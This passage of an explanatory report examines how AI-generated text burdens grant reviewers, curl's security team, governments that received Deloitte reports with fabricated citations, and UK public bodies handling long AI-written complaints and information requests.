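| Ban on AI-written text | Reviewers, if the funder can enforce it | Funder staff and wrongly flagged applicants |
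| Longer wait to reapply | Reviewers | Rejected applicants |
| Lottery among sound proposals | Panels | The strongest applicants |
| Short first-stage proposal | Reviewers and most applicants | People whose ideas need a long explanation |
| Review by fellow applicants | Outside reviewers | Applicants |
| Block grants | National panels | Universities |

A ban probably hurts people who write in a second language most. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* acknowledges that AI can reduce their disadvantage, even if it makes proposals more alike. An applicant who drafts their ideas in Portuguese may need a model to produce fluent English, and the NIH notice does not say whether translating a whole section would make it "substantially developed by AI". Asking applicants to disclose AI use is less strict, but funders quoted in DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) said that AI use is becoming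 hard to define now that everyday programs such as Microsoft Office contain AI features.

Longer waits before reapplying are hardest on people with few eligible years left and on those who learn to write good proposals by failing a few times. Delta's *No stricter rules for European research grant applications* points out that Dutch researchers get this practice from their national funder, while applicants from less successful countries often have less experience. A cap of six applications seems much fairer because it affects very few applicants, but for the same reason it saves little work.

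Under a partial lottery, a panel rejects the unsound proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. The British Academy has awarded some small grants this way since 2022. A lottery is easier to justify if reviewers cannot rank good proposals reliably, and some evidence suggests they cannot. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 British applications and found an average correlation of only 0.24 between individual reviewers' rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Among members of the final panels, the average was 0.38.

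But a lottery needs a threshold for excluding proposals. If only 5% fall below it, selection is almost entirely random, but a higher threshold brings back the difficult judgments. A lottery also rewards people for submitting many proposals, so it would need a cap on the number per person.

Short first-stage proposals, which the ERC protesters wanted, look more promising. Suppose three reviewers each spend four hours on every one of 1,000 full proposals, or 12,000 hours in all. If they instead spent half an hour each on every outline and then read full proposals from only the best 200, they would need 3,900 hours (1,500 + 2,400). Even if the easier form attracted twice as many outlines, the total would be 5,400. But an outline gives reviewers less to judge, which may tempt them to rely on the applicant's name and university.

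Some observatories have applicants for telescope time review one another's proposals. This approach comes closest to making applicants do the work that their applications create. If each application required its author to write three reviews, someone who submitted 40 would have to write 120, so review capacity would grow with demand. But applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and a person who had AI write 40 proposals might well have it write the reviews too.

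Block grants avoid national competitions by giving universities money to distribute themselves. This could work well for small projects, where the cost of a competition is large compared with the award. But the universities then have to choose which projects to fund, and a formula based on past success would favor universities that already have the most funding.

Rees and Wilsdon would put less weight on the proposal and more on the team's record, with AI helping to compare candidates. A record is hard to fake with a chatbot, but early-career researchers have little to show. RoRI acknowledges the risk of bias against them and says transparency would be key to avoiding it. Tom Stafford (2026), who also works at RoRI, mentions interviews as a way to check that applicants understand what they have submitted, again with a risk of bias. Interviews also take up the panel's time, so a funder could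 hold them only for a shortlist.

Some funders want software to screen applications first. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, plans to halve its processing times by 2031, partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In a cybersecurity competition that UKRI funded, AI rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, the organizers, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the applications, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports.

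Yusuf's results help explain the alarm. Scores from the best of six freely available models had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the reviewers' 0.24 with one another. The model's correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, far below the members' 0.38 with one another. Yusuf suggests that such scores might replace one reviewer or help identify the weakest proposals, but not replace the final panel. The models were small and are now old, so current ones may well do better, but even a model that predicted reviewers' scores perfectly would also copy their preferences.

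Those preferences matter more when money is short. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare a study of AI news systems in a language with few speakers to one in English. The English project already has data, measures and early results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. If panels keep choosing on that basis, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it lacks earlier research. Trattner and LaRosa want funders and universities to support worthwhile questions that are not yet ready for a competitive application.

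## Security reports to the curl software project

Unlike research funders, the team behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has published the security reports it receives, including the worthless ones. The program and its code library have perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder and leader, has been writing about the effect of AI on these reports since January 2024.

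A vulnerability report is a message telling a software project that its code contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. It is usually private, because anyone who learns of a flaw before users have the fix can attack them. If curl's security team agrees that the flaw is real, it fixes the code, registers the flaw under a public number called a CVE, and publishes an advisory.

A bug bounty is a reward for a report that turns out to be correct. In April 2019 curl began running one through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many organizations. By 2024 it paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. An outside program, the Internet Bug Bounty, had taken over the funding and also gave curl a share. The rewards therefore cost the project no money, but it still had to spend time on the reports. By October 2024, Stenberg had counted 477 reports, of which 73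 described real vulnerabilities, 92 ordinary bugs and 311 neither.

The team cannot know that a report is false until someone has read the relevant code, and ignoring a true one could leave billions of devices exposed, so security reports come before all other work. The team aims to reply within 24 hours and, as of October 2024, had never missed that target.

### An invented flaw, from filing to closure

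On 28 December 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that lets two computers exchange messages over an open connection. A buffer is a fixed amount of memory set aside for data. If a program copies in more than fits, the excess overwrites neighboring memory, and an attacker who controls the data may be able to run their own code. The sender described this danger in the report, HackerOne's *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, and supplied a fix that would copy no more characters than the buffer can hold.

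Stenberg (2024) recalls in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the report looked better than the average first submission. It was in good English, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Within 19 minutes, he had acknowledged it and read the code three times without finding an overflow. He asked the sender where the overflow happened. The replies to this and later questions contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon as "not applicable". He suspected that a language model had written the replies but could not be sure.

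A law clerk can find out in about five minutes whether a cited case exists. A maintainer can't look up whether a reported overflow is real, and has to read the code to work out whether too much data could ever reach the place where the overflow is said to happen. Stenberg wrote, under the heading "Better crap is worse", that a plausible report takes longer to reject because the maintainer keeps suspecting that they have missed something.

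### Reports, errors and hours

Stenberg (2025) gives yearly counts in the 28 November issue of his weekly email, *Daniel's week*. The curl team received 86 reports in 2024, judged six of them to be "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated reports) and confirmed almost 13% as vulnerabilities. In the first 11 months of 2025 it received 140, judged 28 to be slop and confirmed less than 6%. In his 20 December email, Stenberg writes that twelve reports arrived on HackerOne in one week that month and the team confirmed none of them.

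Those percentages amount to about 11 real vulnerabilities in 2024 and 8 in 2025, even though curl received 54 more reports in 2025. The obvious slop explains only part of the drop in the confirmed share, which still halves without it, from about 14% (11 of 80) to 7% (8 of 112). Stenberg suspects that many of the other senders also relied on AI but hid it better. He has also suggested that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws, but that is hard to reconcile with the far larger number found in 2026.

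The label "slop" is the judgment of people who were tired of these reports. But Stenberg calls his count conservative, and anyone can check it against *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list he posted under the username bagder. The list had 36 entries by late November 2025, which matches his yearly counts plus two reports from 2023.

Three or four of the seven team members look at each report, and each spends half an hour on it, or sometimes up to three hours. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Eight reports came in during one week in July 2025, which amounts to 12 to 96 hours of work. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but he says some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, and one bad report can take all three.

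### Questions, bans and the end of the bounty

In May 2025 the curl team began requiring anyone who submitted a report to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces the announcement. People who answered yes could expect follow-up questions, and the team would instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be slop. Stenberg added that he had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help.

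Neither measure could save much work. Senders can falsely deny using AI, and those who admit it may have found a real flaw and used AI only to write about it in English, which Stenberg has never objected to. The team bans a sender after spending time on the report, and the sender can soon open a new account.

People often suggested charging senders a fee and refunding it for valid reports. This would have been the most direct way to make senders pay for careless work. Stenberg decided against it because handling payments and disputes from many countries would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

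He chose to remove the reward instead. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. The average payment had been $1,220 as of October 2024, so someone who thought they had a one in 20 chance of being paid could expect to gain $61 from a few minutes with a chatbot. Ending the bounty removes that incentive, and unlike a cap on submissions, it doesn't stop anyone from reporting many real flaws. But skilled researchers also lose a source of income. One of them, Harry Sintonen, had earned $29,620 from 25 reports.

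Money may not have been the main problem. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous year, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to the others had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg thinks money is a big part of the explanation, but the other projects offered it too, so something else must have drawn people to curl, and he says he does not know what.

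The first results were also hard to interpret. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week* of 12 February, reported fewer submissions, though some slop was still arriving. But curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, so either change could have caused the drop. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

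### AI tools that found real flaws

While the team was rejecting slop, other people were using AI to find real problems in curl. In 2025, ZeroPath and Aisle, two AI tools that analyze code, listed 809 potential problems. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* on 17 October that the team had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

About 85% of the list therefore led to no fix, yet Stenberg was pleased with it and kept working with the people who had sent it. One likely reason is that they presented the items as potential defects, which the team could work through over time, whereas each vulnerability claimed on HackerOne needs an answer within a day. Many of the fixes also improved curl even when no attacker could have exploited the bug.

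Stenberg wrote in an email of 13 December that all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication had come from AI-powered tools. Seven months earlier, he had said that AI had not helped with a single valid report. But two of the six HackerOne reports that week were slop, so the use of AI had become a poor guide to whether a report was worth reading.

### The change in 2026

The slop nearly disappeared after curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026. In April, Stenberg said 15% to 16% of reports were being confirmed, slightly more than before the surge in slop. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and by late May the team was getting more than one a day, almost all of them involving AI.

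When someone asked Stenberg online what curl had done to improve the reports, he replied, "We changed nothing, the tooling changed". This seems right, because more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, told him they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, and projects with nothing to report had little reason to answer. But Ruby had been one of the projects paying bounties in HackerOne's comparison, which suggests that reports could improve without a project ending its bounty. The number of reports to curl also rose to record levels with no money on offer. Removing the reward may have kept some careless senders away, but the better tools arrived so soon afterwards that nobody can measure how much it helped.

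The table assumes three hours of work to assess each report, which is within Stenberg's range. It does not include time to fix anything.

| Period | Reports | Judged to be slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Hours per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 6 | Almost 13% | About 23 |
| 2025, to 28 November | 140 | 28 | Under 6% | Over 50 |
| 2026, spring | More than one a day | Almost none | 15–16% | About 19 |

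The curl project still receives false reports. About 43% of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, and around 40% identified nothing to fix, down from 65% in the first five and a half years of the bounty. At one report a day, 40% is about 150 a year, whereas the team probably rejected fewer than 60 in 2024. The later false reports are less likely to be invented. Stenberg says a common mistake is to report behavior that curl's documentation already describes.

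The new tools are also bad at judging how serious a problem is. In May 2026 the team received the results of a scan by Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three of the others were documented behavior and one was an ordinary bug.

Anthropic later offered free scans to important open-source projects, and curl signed up. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reviews the 45 issues that the company reported as vulnerabilities on 5 November. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing. Three others were not bugs, and the remaining report suggested a patch that would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's and curl's counts of vulnerabilities differ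 partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as one.

The same scanner had already found the first curl flaw since October 2023 that the team rated high severity. A malicious server could make curl keep using memory after releasing it, and might then run its own code on the computer that was uploading a file. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult and that a crash is more likely. Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, reported the flaw on 15 September 2026. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October.

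### Why accurate reports take time too

A false report requires no further work once the team closes it. When a report is accurate, someone has to write and test a fix, find out which versions contain the flaw, agree on its severity with the sender and write the advisory. This work makes the program safer, and attackers can use the same AI tools to find any flaw the team leaves in place. One of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in the June release had been in the code since March 2001, according to Stenberg's email of 26 June.

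The curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, compared with the nine published in all of 2025 that Stenberg counted in *A curl 2025 review*. In May he wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

Fixes may also be getting less valuable, because many recent reports involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The team has considered ignoring minor vulnerabilities, but the sender of a report can appeal to the organizations that run the CVE system, and someone else may then register the flaw. The team's only option is to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

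AI has made part of the checking easier, because good reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Reproducers used to be difficult to write, and when a report lacks one, the team has to write it. The team still has to decide whether the behavior is a vulnerability, but it can see the behavior happen. Nobody could have supplied a working reproducer for the reported WebSocket overflow, because the overflow didn't exist. A court has no similar way to test a legal argument.

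curl already relies on automatic tests for proposed changes to its code. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and Stenberg says the team need not spend any time on a change until it passes them. This is why he did not expect AI-written code to cause the trouble that AI-written reports did.

Reports have also become much longer. In his email of 27 December, Stenberg mentions one of 736 lines. He now asks senders to begin with a short paragraph in their own words, since he reasons that someone who cannot write it has not understood the flaw. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells people not to paste in huge AI-written explanations. These requests return some of the work to the sender, but the team has to enforce them.

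None of this was enough to keep the workload manageable, so in July 2026 the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. When the pause ended, he knew of no resulting attack but said it was too early to be sure. Companies with paid support contracts kept their service throughout. He had thought the pause might persuade other companies that depend on curl to buy a contract, but none did.

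Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In recent years, more than 90% of submissions had been below high severity. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fixed version is available, which Stenberg regrets but considers unavoidable. He expects public handling to spread the work over more people, but not to reduce the work per report. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's list of 45, 11 still had no fix when he wrote about the list in November.

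## Consultants' reports delivered to governments

In 2025, governments in Australia and Canada accepted and published reports by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited nonexistent research. People outside government found the errors in both. A government that hires a consultant should be better placed to insist on accuracy than the curl team, which has to read reports from strangers, because the government chooses and pays the consultant and can set terms in advance.

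### The Australian welfare review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses an IT system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to automate penalties for people on income support. In December 2024 it hired Deloitte for A$440,000 to review independently whether the system complied with the law and government policy. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed in a Deloitte report. The department later released this query and its letters to Deloitte. The report attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney.

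Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the report's account of *Amato*, a Federal Court case over an automated welfare debt. The report misspelled the judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance has since released. The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing the system's code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used generative AI to shorten its summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. But Deloitte's chief executive later apologized to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed"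 (Deloitte, 2025).

The department published a corrected version on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, count more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. The new version disclosed the use of AI, but the only use mentioned in Deloitte's list of changes is the approved code analysis, which had not caused the errors. This version also needed corrections, and the department replaced it in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

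### What the department checked before accepting the report

Officials looked at the footnotes before delivery. A second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes an email of 1 July 2025 that lists nine broken links and three problems with page numbers. One of the broken links was in footnote 47. In the published report, footnote 48 cites one of the nonexistent books but has no link, so testing the links would not have caught the error. The timetable gave officials until the end of the next day to send comments.

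A check like this shows that the supplier has delivered the agreed document and that it is fit to publish. The department relied on Deloitte for accuracy. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, wrote to the firm that her department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". Officials may also hesitate to question the content of a review they commissioned, because it is independent.

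Lack of subject knowledge only partly explains why the department did not catch the errors earlier. The academic presumably noticed them because they knew the field, but after the journalist's query, the department's own staff checked the references one by one, which mostly took a search engine and patience. They marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review, many for small faults such as a wrong date, and could not find the source in about 20 cases. They were not always consistent, and marked a wrong report number as an error in three footnotes but missed it in two others.

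Checking every reference would have taken 12 hours and cost roughly A$1,800, or 0.4% of the contract price, assuming a rate of A$150 an hour.

After publishing the report, the department also had less reason than an opposing lawyer to look for faults, because errors would embarrass it as well as Deloitte. Rishniw's letter warned of "reputational risk for both the department and Deloitte".

### The Newfoundland health plan

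The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte to plan its health workforce. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) valued the contract at C$1.1 million, but the province paid about C$1.6 million, including tax. The 526-page plan came out in May 2025.

Six months later, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the plan's citations were false or appeared to be. Its reporter, Justin Brake, contacted researchers whom the plan cited as authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, said her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study the plan credited to it and had never had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy said another cited paper did not exist and that she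 had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

The province responded by asking Deloitte to review the whole report, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. This is the cheapest arrangement for the client, but it lets the firm decide how serious its own errors are. Ricochet reports that, in internal emails, staff also recorded Deloitte's approval of a draft press statement. The health department says it consulted the firm only to confirm the review's timeline, and the minister later replaced the draft with her own.

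A government can also introduce errors itself. Two months earlier, Radio-Canada had found false citations in the province's ten-year education plan. The plan's authors said the errors had probably entered after they submitted their draft, and the education department later appeared to confirm this.

### Did the findings stand?

Deloitte said in both countries that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations, and both client departments accepted this. As with conference papers, the rest of a document can still be correct when a reference is false, so whether Deloitte was right depends on what each false reference was meant to support.

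| Claim in the report | Source given for it | How much the claim depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying health workers to stay costs less than replacing them (Newfoundland) | A study that MacLeod says her team never did | Heavily, because it is a claim about costs |
| Recruiting locally is usually cheapest (Newfoundland) | A nonexistent paper | Heavily, for the same reason |
| The pandemic put respiratory therapists under more stress (Newfoundland) | An article The Independent could not find | Very little, because few people would dispute it |
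| Officials need evidence before reducing someone's benefits (Australia) | An invented quotation from a judge | Partly, because real law may support a similar point |
| The system needs a flexible, modular design (Australia) | A real article with the wrong title | Disputed |

The academic objected that Deloitte had cited Carney's article in support of the kind of system Carney argues against. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic in nature" and argued that a modular design would make room for human judgment in complex cases. That may be a good argument for the design, but a reader of the footnote would have thought it was Carney's rather than Deloitte's.

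Deloitte's corrections also cast doubt on its account of how the errors arose. The firm said it had given the AI tool a complete list of sources to format. If the tool had only garbled them, the firm could have restored the originals from the list. But six footnotes had cited various pages of a nonexistent book by Crawford, and the first set of corrections replaced it with a single chapter she had co-written, without page numbers. It also replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with her article on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. The replacements look more like sources someone found afterwards than sources the writers had used.

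Deloitte's answer is stronger for the technical work. Its Australian team examined computer code and interviewed people, and a false footnote about legal theory is no reason to doubt what the team found in the code. Newfoundland's health department says the plan's long-term value is in a model that forecasts staffing needs, which the citations did not affect. But the two Newfoundland claims about costs could influence how the province spends on recruitment. They may be true, but the province still needs real evidence for them.

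### The refund and the unpaid checkers

On 8 September 2025, Rishniw demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587. The contract had tied this payment to a final report that met professional standards, and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The firm paid. The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* says the Department of Finance confirmed the amount at a Senate hearing. (The US$290,000 that The Independent gives for the refund is roughly the price of the whole contract.)

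The refund was about 22% of the contract price. That share comes from the payment schedule and does not measure the damage. Paying another firm the same price to redo the review would have cost the government over A$342,000 more than the refund. At an assumed A$2,000 a day, the refund would cover about 49 days of an outside expert's time, enough to retest some important findings but probably not to repeat a six-month review. But the refund is far more than the cost of correcting the footnotes, so whether it was fair depends largely on whether the findings are sound.

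These figures exclude the time officials spent on letters, meetings and their own audit. Finance also began checking Deloitte's other government work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and employment officials said they might seek more money if the firm had breached the supplier code of conduct. In Newfoundland, the health department was still "reviewing options related to compensation" in March 2026.

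The refund went to the department. Neither the academic who spotted the errors nor the researchers who took the time to disown work they had never written had a contract under which to claim anything. By contrast, an opposing lawyer who finds a fabricated case can ask the court for fees. These volunteers could help only because both governments had published the reports, since outsiders cannot check a consultant's report that stays in an official's files.

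### What contracts can change

Contracts matter more here than in the courts because consultants often have no professional regulator. A Newfoundland resident complained about Deloitte to the province's accounting watchdog. The watchdog concluded that it had no jurisdiction because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and not with Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

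The province's 2023 contract did not mention AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Ten days after Brake's first story, the province began changing its contract templates. Bidders must now declare every intended use of AI. The province can assess the risks at any time, audit how AI is used and order a supplier to disable AI functions, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. As of March 2026, Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no AI provisions in their procurement documents.

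Disclosure would probably not have prevented the Australian errors. The department had approved one use of AI, but the errors came from another that staff had not disclosed, despite the firm's own policy. A declaration does make a breach easier to prove and may prompt officials to check the report more closely. Audit rights have a similar limit, because an audit can establish which tools a supplier used, but someone still has to open the sources to learn whether the report is right.

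A warranty of accuracy is simpler because the supplier is liable whether a person or a program made the mistake. The Australian condition about professional standards worked much like such a warranty. It also gave the department a specific sum to reclaim, although the department had already paid by then. The department would have been in a stronger position if it had withheld the last payment for a few months. Three months would have been long enough, because the journalist's query arrived seven weeks after delivery. The same delay would have been too short in Newfoundland, and suppliers would presumably charge more if they had to wait for payment.

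All of these remedies depend on someone finding the errors. Checking a sample of references would help more here than it does in a court, because one invented source is reason enough to send the whole report back. The department's staff found roughly 20 untraceable references out of 141 in the Australian report. At that rate, an official who checks 20 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, and at five minutes each the check takes 100 minutes. The method is much weaker when errors are rare. If the Newfoundland plan had 400 references and only four were false, the same sample would have had less than a 20% chance of catching any of them. Suppliers could make fuller checks faster by attaching the cited page for every reference.

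The threat of losing future business might also make firms more careful, but governments do not always carry it out. In December 2025, Canada's federal government defended a contract worth up to C$1.1 million with a Canadian branch of Deloitte for advice on using AI. It had awarded the contract before the firm acknowledged the Newfoundland errors (The Canadian Press, *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes*, 2025).

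Two disputes in 2026 involve errors that no reference check would catch. Western Australia wants a refund from Deloitte for an AI-aided university report that contained wrong sums as well as fake references, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). In New Zealand, Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, says AI wrote "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing. *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) reports that the Deloitte document counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million, and that Deloitte has not offered a refund.

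The council should be able to catch such mistakes using its own payroll records. But the Wellington report has a disclaimer in its fine print that its assumptions need validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. A warranty of accuracy would be worth little alongside such a disclaimer, so a government that wants the supplier to do the checking has to negotiate both clauses together.

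## Complaints and information requests to British public bodies and regulators

Anyone can write to a British council to complain about a missed bin collection or ask to see its records, and staff have to deal with the letter in whatever form it arrives. The council cannot set terms for the public in advance, as a government can for a consultant.

The duty to answer is strictest for information requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer a written request that gives the sender's name and address and describes the information wanted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, says a request can be valid even if it cites court cases that don't exist, because people also make mistakes without AI (*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

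The rules on complaints vary more. Social landlords have a statutory code for handling them, while the government has only encouraged councils to adopt the *Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman Complaint Handling Code*. Ignoring a complaint is still risky for a council because the resident can take it to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public services for free. An article in Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, says public bodies have legal duties to consider, verify and respond to what people send them.

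A bad letter can also contain a real grievance. Suppose a resident sends a council 40 AI-written pages about her mother's home care. Page 12 relies on an Australian judgment that has no force in England, but the council needs to find the statement on page 31 that no carer has come for three weeks.

### Why reading takes longer than checking

A lawyer who files a brief can usually check it with less effort than the court can. When a resident complains to a council about a missed care visit, the council is often better able to check the facts, because the resident cannot see its records of whether the carer came. The resident could more easily check the legal claims in the complaint, or leave them out.

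Staff can often skip checking the legal claims too. A council can apologize for three weeks of missed visits without finding out whether the Australian judgment is real. So most of the extra work is reading the letter and working out what the resident wants. At two minutes a page, a two-page complaint takes four minutes to read and a 200-page one takes nearly seven hours.

False legal claims are harder to ignore when someone has to rule on them. IBTimes UK's *Drivers Using AI to Beat Parking Fines Exposed* reports that an adjudicator found fake case law in drivers' appeals against London parking penalties. A planning officer who accepts an invented policy cited in an objection could give bad advice on whether to approve a building. But the developer has a reason to check the objections, as an opposing lawyer would.

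### What staff report and what the counts show

Most of the evidence on AI-written letters comes from the people who answer them. On 8 November 2026 the Guardian reported that British public bodies were struggling with what it called an "AI clog". EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026) says that Hollie Wickens, who works for a Labour MP, told the Guardian that about half of the office's emails now involve AI in some way.

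A Chinese summary of the investigation, Song's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), gives more detail. An organization of local government lawyers said that most complaints were now ten times as long, and that the longest it knew of was about 200 pages. Some letters cited foreign cases that do not apply in Britain. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said caseloads had at least doubled in some offices.

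HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* reports that hospitals also receive such letters, some dozens of pages long, with inaccurate legal arguments and invented information. Newport's council sees a "wave" of AI-assisted emails that is "only growing", according to Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*. Another Welsh council, Rhondda Cynon Taf, said in its annual report on social services complaints that more complainants were likely using AI (Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

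These are impressions, and staff cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote an email. They may overlook a short, clear message drafted with AI and remember the 200-page one. But they can notice that letters have become much longer without knowing who or what wrote them, so their reports are better evidence about length than about the share of letters written with AI.

Counts of requests and complaints are firmer, but they do not show how many involved AI.

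| What was counted | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests to Transport for London, 2025–26 | 4,769 | Up 5% on the previous peak |
| Information requests to central government, January to March 2026 | 20,592 | Down 10% on a year earlier |
| Complaints to the ombudsman for English councils, 2025–26 | 27,625 | Up 33% on a year earlier |
| London parking appeals decided, latest reporting year | Almost 43,200 | Up nearly 24% on a year earlier |

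Transport for London's record is about 230 requests above its previous peak, or between four and five more a week. The central government figure comes from the official bulletin, *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), and is the lowest for a first quarter since 2023. The ICO suggests AI may explain why many public bodies received more requests in 2025. If so, the effect was not large enough to keep the central government total rising in early 2026.

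The increase in complaints about English councils is much larger and followed a 16% rise the year before. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, calls the increase a sign of a growing gap between what residents expect and what they receive. The announcement does not mention AI. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%, while those about adult care rose by 23%. People making either kind of complaint had access to the same chatbots, so AI alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

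Parking appeals rose partly because councils and other authorities issued 13% more penalty notices in London. Appeals per notice rose by only about 10%.

The Housing Ombudsman (2026) raised the annual fee it charges social landlords from £8.03 to £9.64 per home because of rising complaint volumes, although there is no proof that AI is responsible for the rise. A landlord with 10,000 homes will pay £16,100 more a year. The ombudsman also plans to explore fees that recognize good complaint handling. This seems sensible because landlords can prevent many complaints by doing repairs on time, but under a flat fee, careful and careless landlords pay the same amount per home.

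### The Information Commissioner's guidance

*ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests* (Eichler, 2026) reported the ICO's advice in May. The ICO treats AI as another way of writing a request and thinks the existing rules are generally adequate for it. It encourages staff to politely correct false statements about the law and to ask what the person wants if the request is unclear.

The Act also lets public bodies refuse some requests. The first ground is cost. The Greater London Authority's *FOI information requests Nov 2025* (2025) shows how this works. Someone had asked about the cost and effectiveness of the authority's own handling of information requests. The authority gave details of the staff involved but refused to search its correspondence for the rest, because doing so would exceed its limit of £450. At the official rate of £25 an hour, that is 18 hours of work. (The refusal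 also illustrates why there is so little data on what these requests cost.)

The cost limit on information requests covers the time needed to find and extract information, but not the time spent working out what a long request means, which is much of the work that AI adds. A body that refuses a request on cost must also help the sender narrow it.

The second ground is that a request is vexatious or repeated. The ICO says this might apply if someone uses AI to send many similar requests, disrupt a body's work or reopen matters it has closed. It might also apply to a group that sends many related requests as part of a campaign. These powers, like a court's filing ban, do little about hundreds of residents who each send one rambling request in good faith.

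The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) argues that other regulators can apply the same approach without new legal powers. It advises them to narrow the issues early instead of replying to everything a chatbot has produced. This could save a lot of time, although someone still has to read enough of the submission to decide which issues to keep.

The ICO also suggests wording for public bodies' websites. It advises people to check before sending a request that they are asking only for what they want, and that the request is short, clear, appropriate in tone and free of obvious factual errors. The Greater London Authority's *Freedom of information* page already carries this advice. Publishing it takes little effort, but a council cannot fine a resident who ignores it in the way a court can fine a lawyer.

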